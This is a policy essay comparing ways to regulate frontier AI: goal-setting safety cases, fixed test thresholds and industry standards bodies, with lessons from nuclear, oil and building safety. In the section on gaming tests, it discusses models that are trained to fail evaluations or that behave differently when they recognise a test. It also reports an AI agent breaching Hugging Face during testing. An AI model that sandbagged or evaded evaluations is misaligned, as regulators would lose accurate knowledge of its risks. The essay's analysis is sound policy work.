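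Under the model condition, the developer must act before anyone makes the discovery. Testing only for listed dangers would probably be inadequate under paragraph 1, so the developer also needs a way to find others, such as testers with time to explore and a channel for staff to report surprises.

Once the tester has found the problem, the developer must tell the regulator and measure how serious it is. No standard test exists, so the developer has to devise one. It might have the model phone 200 control room staff who have agreed to take part, posing as a colleague, and count how many obey its instruction. Suppose 60 do. The developer then stops the model from imitating real people's voices and repeats the test, and 4 obey. In its safety case, the developer has to report both results and explain why it cannot reasonably reduce the risk further.

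Inspectors may accept the case, or they may ask why the developer does not simply remove live speech. If they have used their power under paragraph 5, the release must wait for their consent. Once they are satisfied, the developer adds the phone test to its arrangements. The regulator can then approve that part, so the developer cannot quietly drop the test later. Inspectors will probably expect something similar from other companies whose models can speak, and after a few years the test might become an ordinary fixed rule. Only that last step would require a change in the law.

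### A regulator able to say no

The model condition fails if the regulator cannot reject a safety case. Suppose the developer argues in its safety case that voice imitation is a minor problem because criminals have always impersonated people. If the inspectors don't know enough to disagree, or can't hold up the release, the developer decides what counts as "adequate". The licence then achieves little more than California's SB 53.

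Supporters of goal-setting concede this. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have considerable discretion and the power to correct a company's practices. They warn about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This warning is awkward for them because they also want regulators to collaborate with developers and suggest putting officials in developers' offices. Their three recommendations also depend on one another. A legislature can create a duty with a single act, but hiring and training good inspectors takes much longer, and without them the duty will be vague and unenforceable.

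The Robens committee believed in self-regulation, but it still wanted prosecution for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences, and it complained that penalties were too small to affect larger firms. Coglianese and Crum compare their approach to walking a dog on a leash, with the AI company holding the leash. This protects other people only while the company keeps a firm grip, and one of their own examples shows how it can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its human supervisor was supposed to take over if the system failed, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. Somebody outside the company needs to be able to find out, before an accident, that human oversight is not working.

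### What would have to be false

The position is wrong only if at least one of these statements is false. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more fixed rules might then be better, although the fourth statement mainly supports oversight.

1. Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly. This would be false if experts could explain step by step how a model would cause a disaster, and the explanation still held for the next generation of models.
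2. Many safety practices are immature. This would be false if reliable tests and safeguards existed and a legislator could describe them precisely.
3. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices. This would be false if universities or government institutes could do it equally well.
4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. If this were false, goal-setting duties could work without close oversight.
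5. Regulators know less than developers. This would be false if the state had enough experts, and enough access to the models, to write good detailed rules itself.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This would be false if inspectors regularly accepted safety cases that were well written but wrong.
7. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept. This would be false if, for instance, investors refused to fund models that a regulator might block.

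## The case for fixed technical rules

Supporters of fixed rules doubt that governments will soon have inspectors who can reject a weak safety case. They want the law to name the tests, limits and deadlines, so that enforcing it takes much less expertise.

### Why fix the requirement in advance

Almost anyone can check whether a company has followed a fixed rule. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a panel of experts that Governor Newsom convened wants to cut this to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A journalist who knows when a company discovered an incident and when it reported it can tell whether it met either deadline. The EU's duty to report "without undue delay" is harder to check, because somebody has to decide how much delay was reasonable.

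Fixed rules also give a company legal certainty, because it can check in advance whether it is acting lawfully. American developers currently have little such certainty. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. The group's blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, complains that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". With a published pass mark, a company could find out whether its model would pass before planning a launch, and officials would find it harder to block a company for political reasons.

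Fixed rules also stop companies from gaining by doing less than their rivals. Suppose a good safeguard takes three weeks to install, and the law only requires "adequate" safeguards. A developer that persuades itself that a one-week version is adequate reaches customers two weeks before a more careful rival, which then has a reason to lower its own standard. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a policy paper, warns that competition may lead companies to compromise on safety, and recommends binding, uniform standards. A uniform rule still costs small companies a larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones, and it doesn't bind rivals in countries that have no such rule.

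The fourth argument is that weak regulators can enforce fixed rules more easily. A state Attorney General with four lawyers and no AI specialists would need expert witnesses to prove that a company's safeguards are inadequate, and the company could answer with the people who built the model. To prove that the company skipped a compulsory test, she would only need to show that no test took place. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1995 that rules also embolden officials, who can point to the rule when they make an unpopular decision instead of defending a personal judgement.

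Finally, a fixed limit is harder to argue away when a lot of money is at stake. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, according to an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. A company that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them loses heavily from any pause, so its executives may sincerely conclude that the existing safeguards are adequate. A limit that the legislature set a year earlier doesn't depend on their judgment. Companies can lobby to relax it, but the legislature would have to relax it in public and for every developer at once.

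### When a rule is worth writing

Economists have a fairly simple way to compare the costs and benefits of fixed rules. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard, such as "take reasonable care", after somebody has acted. A good rule costs more to write than a standard, but people can then look up what it requires cheaply. Under a standard, they have to pay lawyers to predict what it means, and courts have to interpret it.

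A rule is cheaper overall than a standard when the saving per use, multiplied by the number of uses, is greater than the extra cost of writing the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard. Applying the standard costs the company and the regulator $50,000 each time, mostly in legal and expert advice, and applying the rule costs $10,000. The rule saves $40,000 each time, so it pays for itself after 50 uses. This is why Kaplow finds that rules do better when the same kind of conduct recurs often. A use is any occasion when somebody has to find out what the law requires, including the many that never reach a court.

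The amount of detail in a rule affects both how much work it takes and how accurate it is. In 1983 the legal scholar Colin Diver compared three ways to keep unfit pilots from flying airliners. The law could ban pilots over 60, ban anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident, or publish tables of medical measurements that disqualify a pilot. The age limit is easy to apply but grounds many healthy pilots. The tables would lead to fewer mistakes but take a great deal of research to compile. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is rather like the age limit, since it is easy to state but a weak indicator of what a particular model can do. A set of tests for dangerous capabilities would be closer to the medical tables.

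Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so their conduct may not recur often enough for a fixed rule to recover the cost of writing it. Suppose a rule costs $2 million to write and saves $40,000 per release. If eight developers each release six frontier models a year, the rule saves $1.92 million a year, slightly less than it cost. If lawmakers had to rewrite it every year at the same cost, it would never pay for itself.

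Other conduct recurs far more often. Engineers at a single company may log in to the systems that hold its model weights thousands of times a month, and software in a training environment may try to reach the internet at any hour. By Kaplow's reasoning, a rule about who can have access, or about blocking outside connections, would soon justify the effort of writing it. Ben Lorica, who is generally cautious about new AI regulation, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. His *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) finds security during training the least controversial area for new requirements, because much of it is "basic hygiene".

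If one bad release could do billions of dollars of damage, a rule that made developers safer might be worth writing even if it applied only a few dozen times. But a badly chosen rule would also do more damage, so lawmakers would need to put more work into getting it right. Licensing weakens the case for fixed rules, because a regulator that approves a company's arrangements in advance tells the company what an open-ended duty means before it acts. With eight companies, the regulator could do this for each one. Kaplow's result therefore supports fixed rules strongly for routine conduct at AI companies and much less strongly for judging new models.

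### Hazard levels set by government

The most direct proposal for fixed levels is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American document from November 2026. It calls for a common hazard scale that sets danger levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it together and publish it within six months.

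The proposal borrows from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. At biosafety level 4, staff who handle Ebola work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. A laboratory manager usually knows which virus the laboratory holds and can look up the precautions for it, but an AI developer first has to test what its model can do. A hazard scale for AI would be only as good as those tests.

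The framework doesn't remove the need for experts either. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and test whether the safeguards match each model's risk. The scale would specify which safeguards a dangerous model needs, but examiners would still have to judge which level the model belonged to and whether its safeguards worked. This weakens the argument that fixed rules suit a weak regulator.

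Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls for a "rules-based approach" in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, but uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases. The group wants government to set the standards, but the safeguards need only be "adequate", so the duty could still be goal-setting even though the procedure would be fixed.

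Who sets a standard is a separate question from how specific it is, though campaigners often treat the two as one. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding standards set by government rather than by companies. Newsom's panel made much the same demand, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A government could meet that demand with a pass mark or with a single sentence requiring acceptable risk. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

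Some bills in Congress fix procedures and thresholds but leave the central judgement open. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The company would know how long the review could last, but the agency would still decide what to recommend, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a more open-ended duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

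### A model rule

A fixed rule on testing for one dangerous capability might read like this. The test and the figures are invented.

> 1. Before a developer releases a frontier model, an accredited laboratory must give the model Biology Test 4.
> 2. The laboratory must switch off the model's safeguards and draw 300 questions at random from the regulator's question bank.
> 3. A model that answers 120 or more questions correctly is a Level 3 model. A developer must not release a Level 3 model without the safeguards listed in Schedule 2.
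> 4. The laboratory must send the score to the regulator at least 30 days before release.

Under a fixed rule, an official with no training in biology can compare the score with the pass mark of 120 and the date of the report with the date of release. The developer can plan its launch around both requirements, and its competitors take the same test. A company that disagrees with the pass mark must still comply with it, so the regulator can enforce the rule without first winning an argument about what is adequate.

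The voice-imitating model from the previous section might be able to fool the staff of an electricity grid, but the rule covers only biology, so the model could easily pass this test and its developer could release it. The rule also gives no way to tell whether 120 is the right threshold. A model that scores 120 needs all the extra safeguards while one that scores 119 needs none, although the two are almost equally dangerous. The score may also depend on whether the laboratory lets the model search the web or use other software, which the rule doesn't specify.

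Chance also affects the classification. A model that would answer 42 per cent of the whole question bank correctly would average 126 out of 300, which puts it in Level 3, but the random selection of questions would give it a score below 120 about 22 per cent of the time. If the developer may repeat the test and submit the lowest score, four attempts give it a 64 per cent chance of avoiding Level 3. The rule therefore needs another paragraph saying that the first result counts, and probably one on web access too.

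The question bank is the hardest part, whether officials or an outside body write it. In its comments on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that the proposals' most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". It expects these to take several years to develop. A legislature can write the four paragraphs above quickly, but they would have no effect until somebody had built Biology Test 4.

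### Passing the test and missing the point

Critics of fixed rules reply that companies will satisfy the letter of a rule and miss its purpose. The best-known example is Volkswagen, which sold more than 500,000 diesel cars in the United States between 2009 and 2015 with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them.

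The Volkswagen case is less damaging to fixed rules than it first appears. Volkswagen passed the specified test but broke another American rule, which bans "defeat devices" that weaken pollution controls in normal driving. Once regulators had found the software, the numerical limit made the violation easy to demonstrate. If the law had imposed only a duty to keep emissions as low as reasonably practicable, Volkswagen could have argued about what was practicable. An inspector judging whether its arrangements were adequate might have relied on the same misleading test results. The EU later improved its test by requiring new types of car to pass on the road as well as in the laboratory.

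An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by training its model to fail questions that resemble Biology Test 4 while leaving the underlying ability intact. Unlike a car, a model might also recognise a test and behave differently without anyone at the company intending it. Testers could keep the questions secret and test models in conditions closer to ordinary use. A ban on training models to do badly in tests would be equivalent to the ban on defeat devices, though a regulator might struggle to prove that a developer had done it deliberately.

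A fixed definition can also miss its target even when nobody tries to evade it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during an internal test at OpenAI. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to slow down or stop. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's precise terms, including a threshold of $100 million in training costs, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved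 a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would apparently not have covered it.

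## The case for rules written by an expert standards body

If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act as drafted, only Congress could later amend it to cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Supporters of an expert standards body want to keep such details out of statutes. The law would require powerful models to meet the body's current standard, and the body's engineers would write the tests and replace them as models improve.

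For a developer, each test is still a fixed rule. Suppose Biology Test 4, the invented test from the previous section, did not let a model search the web, and newer models turned out to be dangerous mainly when they could search it. A legislature might need a year to change the test, while a standards body could change it in its next revision. The body would also decide what is good enough for all companies at once, whereas a regulator with goal-setting conditions has to settle it with each company.

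### The Hassabis proposal

The best-known version is by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July 2026, proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, paid for by brokerage firms, that writes rules for those firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves most of its rules and hears appeals.

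The AI body would work roughly like this:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", whoever built it, and all other models are exempt.
2. The developer gives the body its model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safety controls.
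4. After release, the developer and the body work together to fix any critical flaw.
5. The body revises its tests, perhaps every quarter at first, and drops those that have become too easy.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had met this standard, or by when, so the voluntary stage could last a long time. His wording also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model much later.

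A developer can find out whether a benchmark threshold covers its model only by testing the model, which California's threshold of computing operations does not require. Frequent revision also costs money. On the invented figures in the previous section, a fixed test saves companies and the regulator $1.92 million a year. Leaving aside any disasters it prevents, four revisions a year would pay for themselves only if each cost less than $480,000. A developer that starts training in January may also find in June that the test it prepared for no longer applies.

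The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI praised the proposal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Washington's plan and the companies' own

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Their unnamed sources described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design. AI companies would help set its standards, as would Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. The president had not yet reviewed the plan, and it was unclear what the tests would be or who would pay for them.

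The SEC knows little about biology or hacking, but there was a legal reason to choose it. According to Fortune (2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, so a private AI body might also need a government official to confirm a ban on a model. The SEC can take up to 240 days to approve a FINRA rule proposal, so an AI body that revised its tests every quarter would need a faster procedure.

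The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the three companies had then decided to set up a body themselves, without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had said what it could do to a member that ignored it.

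In the same month, President Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and each will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Because each company sets its own standards, the accord is closer to California's SB 53, without enforcement by the Attorney General, than to FINRA.

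### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Both do less than some descriptions suggest.

The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that early versions would have created something close to a set of competing standards bodies. The Attorney General would have approved private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In one version, a certificate gave the developer a defence if the model injured someone. A later version only presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

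Lawmakers then replaced certification with a state commission that was to develop standards for auditors. On 24 August they removed the commission and the state-written standards as well, a change welcomed by BSA, a software industry trade group.

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two organisations could test the same model quite differently. Working groups that include engineers from rival AI companies will help the agency identify standards. But no developer has to meet those standards, hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit.

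An audit done to one of the identified standards may still help a company in court, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records and the hospital sues the developer. The developer can show the court a good audit report, but the hospital can argue that the auditor missed the fault.

From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering with the agency, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, must keep their reports for ten years, and can lose their registration for breaking the rules. Newsom later ordered the register to open earlier, in 2027.

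Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The two laws regulate who may carry out audits, but they do not require frontier developers to be audited. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier safety that law is mainly SB 53, which sets no standard for safeguards, so even a strict auditor might have to pass a weak framework.

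### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

American nuclear companies have run a body of this kind for nearly fifty years. In March 1979, a fairly minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's accident had hurt all of them, and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

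INPO works by peer review. A team that includes experienced staff from other nuclear companies visits a power station, watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and reports to the station's managers. INPO keeps the reports confidential. Its standards describe excellent performance, whereas the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces a legal minimum.

David Victor, a professor of public policy, argued in the Los Angeles Times that INPO succeeded because it separated learning about risks from punishing companies. A shift manager has less reason to hide a mistake from visitors who cannot fine his employer. Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer. His claim is plausible, but the Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO's share of the improvement is hard to measure.

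INPO also needed the Commission's power to shut stations. At the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the owner's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission found that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the station to shut. INPO then sent the owner a damning letter, and the owner's top executives soon left. The companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would play INPO's role without a regulator like the Commission alongside it.

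The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so an engineer gave away little by helping another company. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Victor expects few of them to lend out key employees or risk their trade secrets. He suggests recruiting a well-paid permanent staff instead. He also thinks that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear government regulation, and that the US government can no longer credibly threaten it. The export controls of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for about two weeks, suggest that the government can still make companies afraid, though not predictably.

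### Who controls the body

A body funded by the industry may come to serve the industry's interests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' products, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this the closest analogy to AI companies paying their own evaluators. California forbids verification organisations from accepting fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may still be lenient with a client.

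FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, and Hassabis wants independent experts on the board he proposes. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and bar AI companies from paying for the writing of standards, though they could fund shared testing equipment. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the industry would still have an advantage in expertise, since many of the people able to write a good test work for the companies or used to.

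Voting rules matter as well. In 1980 the largest American maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, feared that a private fire-safety association would approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. Steel companies signed up 230 new members to attend the association's annual meeting and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Many states and cities copied the code into law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of buildings across much of the country.

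### Antitrust law

A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel company was not immune from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. Rival AI developers that write standards together face the same legal risk. An agreement on how to test for biological weapons is probably legal, because it helps customers and excludes no one unfairly. But Hassabis also suggests that his standards body could coordinate "a slowdown in development" if the danger became serious enough, and an agreement among competitors to delay products is much closer to what the law forbids.

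Government supervision is the usual answer to antitrust concerns. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed members of the New York Stock Exchange to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee the rates. A standards body backed by statute could have similar protection. The Standards Authority, which the companies plan to run without oversight, would have much less, and its lawyers might advise it to avoid the hardest decisions.

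### When the test becomes a pass mark

Developers could train their models for the body's tests, as they could for any fixed test. Hassabis expects the body to rely on the companies' help with its first tests, then later to write its own and keep them secret. Secret tests would give companies less of the legal certainty that fixed rules are supposed to provide.

A pass may also reassure people too much. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a one-time certificate fails when the system keeps changing. For example, a developer might pass in March and connect the model to new tools in April. Quarterly revision helps with known dangers, but not with surprises like the voice-imitating model.

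British nuclear regulation partly solves this problem. Published standards count there as relevant good practice, but a licensee that meets them must still keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An AI law could do the same, making a standards body's tests the normal way to comply and adding a goal-setting duty to cover dangers that the tests miss.

### Developers outside the United States

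Hassabis would apply his standards to frontier models from any country. TechCentral, a South African news site, pointed out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Once testing was compulsory, the government could bar untested models from sale in the United States. A ban would matter less to developers such as Zhipu that publish their model weights, because anyone can download the weights and run the model, and nobody can recall it.

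Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has noted that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because countries faced serious consequences for ignoring them. Without a penalty, he said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Victor would address this by starting with the few large companies operating in the United States, which control most of the frontier market, and expanding later. Governments in Europe and Asia may be slow to follow a body that American companies pay for.

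Some countries have begun working on common standards without the United States. In November, Canada, France and four other countries signed a declaration in which ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to allow some independent testing and follow common technical standards. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google, which owns Hassabis's company.

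## How the two approaches have performed in other industries

Frontier AI laws are too new to show whether goals or fixed rules work better. The oil, chemical, building and nuclear industries have decades of experience with both, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases.

### A committee that declined to choose

The American agency that regulates oil and gas pipelines asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, when it should use prescriptive rules and when it should use flexible ones, which the agency called "performance-based". A committee of 14 specialists studied five regulators of pipelines and offshore oil in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway, and published its findings in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018).

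The committee did not find either approach better in general. It considered claims about their advantages "too often anecdotal" and found no systematic research into which approach works under which conditions. It also thought the usual labels confuse people. A law can address one hazard or all of a company's major hazards, and it can specify what the company must do or what result it must achieve, so there are four types of law.

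| | The law fixes what the company does | The law fixes the result |
|---|---|---|
| One hazard | Protect steel pipes from rust with a small electric current | Keep the pressure in a pipeline below a limit set by a formula |
| All major hazards | Run a safety management system, or write a safety case | Pay for the damage after an accident |

Condition 17 of the nuclear licence, on management systems, belongs in the bottom left-hand corner. Such duties don't require any particular safety record, although people often call them performance-based. A British oil company can break its duty to manage risk by analysing its risks badly, even if it has no accidents, and an explosion doesn't automatically mean that it has broken that duty.

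A rule that sets a fixed result can also leave a company less choice than it seems to. In 2007 the US government cut one of its limits on engine emissions by nearly 90 per cent, and most manufacturers could meet the new limit only by fitting a catalytic converter.

The National Academies committee advised regulators to consider the hazard, the industry and their own staff before choosing an approach. Rust on steel pipes has a well-understood cause and a reliable remedy, so a prescriptive rule suits it. Company size also matters. When the pipeline agency required hundreds of small gas utilities to write their own risk plans, many complained that they had too few engineers and would rather be told what to do. The agency eventually helped develop software to write the plans. Large multinational companies generally prefer flexible duties, though their preference is not evidence that such duties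 improve safety. Frontier AI developers are more like these companies than like small gas utilities.

### Pollution plans at 31,000 factories

The best measurement comes from factory pollution. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The states did not specify what changes to make or how much pollution to cut.

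Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare factories in these 14 states with factories in states that had no such law. Without that comparison, a national fall in pollution could be mistaken for an effect of the laws. She estimated that the planning laws cut toxic releases by about 30 per cent relative to the other states, after allowing for other differences. Plants that had to plan were also more likely to change their processes so that they produced less waste in the first place.

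After six years, the plants subject to planning laws no longer showed a statistically significant improvement. Managers may have made the cheap changes first and then run out of them, or planning may have become a routine that nobody took seriously.

Bennear compared a planning law with no planning law, so her study doesn't show whether a fixed limit on releases would have worked better. The states also chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that did may have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure. In addition, factories reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. A manager writing his first pollution plan may find a leak he had never counted, and his factory will then appear to have become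 dirtier.

Other, weaker evidence points the same way. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study of nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years, found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent. In their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer reported that insurance claims for damage at large chemical plants fell by 40 per cent in roughly the ten years after the US government required the plants to manage their accident risks. They had no comparison group and warned against assuming that the regulation had caused the fall.

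### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha and Macondo

In the 1980s, Britain regulated oil platforms mainly through detailed rules on matters such as construction, firefighting equipment and lifeboats. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance and covered the gap with a plate that was not leak-tight. Gas escaped and exploded. The walls between the platform's modules could resist fire but not a blast, and most of the crew could not reach the lifeboats. The disaster killed 167 people.

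The platform's work permit system should have warned the night shift about the valve, but staff had become careless in using it. A government inspector had visited the month before without finding the problem. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. He also complained that many regulations prescribed solutions instead of objectives and had fallen behind the technology.

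Britain adopted his main recommendation. A company must now write a safety case for each installation and show the Health and Safety Executive that it has used sound, systematic methods to identify and control every risk of a major accident. It must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The government also took offshore safety away from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. Norway had made a similar change after a floating platform, the Alexander L. Kielland, capsized in 1980.

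Many specific requirements survived in the new regime. The regulation on evacuation requires a company to have equipment for getting people off safely, but does not say how many places it must have. The Executive's Approved Code of Practice recommends enclosed lifeboats with places for 150 per cent of the people on board, "unless an alternative standard is justified". A platform with a crew of 200 therefore normally needs 300 places, so that there is room for everyone if fire blocks some of the boats.

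The United States kept to detailed rules for longer. Its offshore regulations on poisonous hydrogen sulphide gas specify that warning signs must be yellow with black lettering. But in April 2010, no regulation required the pressure test that shows whether the cement in a well is holding back the oil and gas, or explained how to interpret the result. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was finishing BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico that month, ran the test anyway, saw abnormal readings and persuaded themselves that the well had passed. The well blew out, and the valves on the seabed that should have sealed it failed. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

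Afterwards the regulator made the test compulsory for wells of this kind. It also required every operator to have a safety management system, which it had first proposed in 2006. The operator must analyse its hazards, write procedures for making changes, train its staff and investigate incidents, but the rule does not set a maximum level of risk.

At first the operators audited themselves. Officials told the National Academies committee that companies seemed more interested in documenting their systems than in using them, and tended to adopt standard systems instead of designing their own. The regulator then required outside auditors. It lacked the expertise to accredit them, so it gave that job to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association.

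### Leaky homes in New Zealand

Critics of goal-setting often cite New Zealand. Its Building Act 1991 led to a national code that stated the results buildings had to achieve and mostly left out methods. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. A builder could follow an official design, which complied automatically, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that a different design would work.

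Many builders at the time were putting up plastered houses in a Mediterranean style, often with little or no roof overhang. They commonly fixed the cladding straight onto the timber frame, which left no gap for water to drain. Rain got in through cracks and around windows, and the frames rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected and the total cost would be about NZ$11.3 billion.

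In a 2003 study that the National Academies committee cites, Peter May blamed the wording of the code. The standards were so vague that officials struggled to make sure buildings met them. The certifiers also had a reason to be lenient, because they competed with the councils for builders' business. But a detailed technical standard was also one of the causes, because a change to it in the mid-1990s had allowed builders to use untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet.

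The government replaced the Act in 2004 and kept the code's goals. It began licensing builders and vetting the councils that approve buildings, and private certifiers disappeared. Officials also made the approved design for walls much more specific. A designer now scores a house on features such as its exposure to wind, its height and the width of its eaves. Above a certain score, the wall needs a drained cavity behind the cladding. A designer can still propose a different wall, but has to prove that it will work.

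### Grenfell Tower

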